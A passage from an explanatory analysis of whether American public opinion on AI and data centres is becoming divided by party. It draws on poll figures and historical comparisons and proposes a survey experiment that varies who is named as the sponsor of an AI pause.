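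Even this survey could miss a gradual separation between the parties. The gap on the cause of climate change grew by 42 points in 25 years. At that rate, a gap on AI would take about six years to widen by 10 points. The gap on COVID-19 grew by 13 points in four months, and a separation that fast would probably show up in the next survey. Pollsters should also report the gap among people who follow politics closely, because they usually receive party cues first.

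Data centres are a test of whether Trump's supporters are following him. Between January and July 2026, support for a data centre near their home fell from 36 to 22 per cent among Harris voters and from 45 to 34 per cent among Trump voters, according to BTW Media. The gap between the two groups grew by only 3 points. Republican politicians' messages about data centres also turned negative in early 2026, but may have started to become more positive again, according to a Washington Post analysis summarised by FlowingData. If that continues and Republican voters' support then rises, leaders are probably driving opinion.

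Voters must also notice a difference between the parties before they can sort by it. In the NBC poll, which ArcaMax also reports, 57 per cent trusted neither party on AI or saw little difference between them. That is about the same as the 56 per cent who saw no difference on racial fairness in 1960, three years before sorting on race became visible. The two questions were worded differently, but a sharp fall in the AI figure would be an early sign that voters were starting to sort by party on AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* gives another baseline from early 2026, when 24 per cent thought Harris and Trump would have done about equally well on regulating AI, compared with 7 per cent on immigration.

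Pollsters could cheaply run the missing experiment by describing the same AI pause to everyone and randomly varying whether they name its sponsor as a Democrat, a Republican, Trump or no one. With 500 Republicans in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 6 percentage points, so a 7-point shift would be just large enough to detect. Repeating the experiment every year would show whether party names were coming to matter more.
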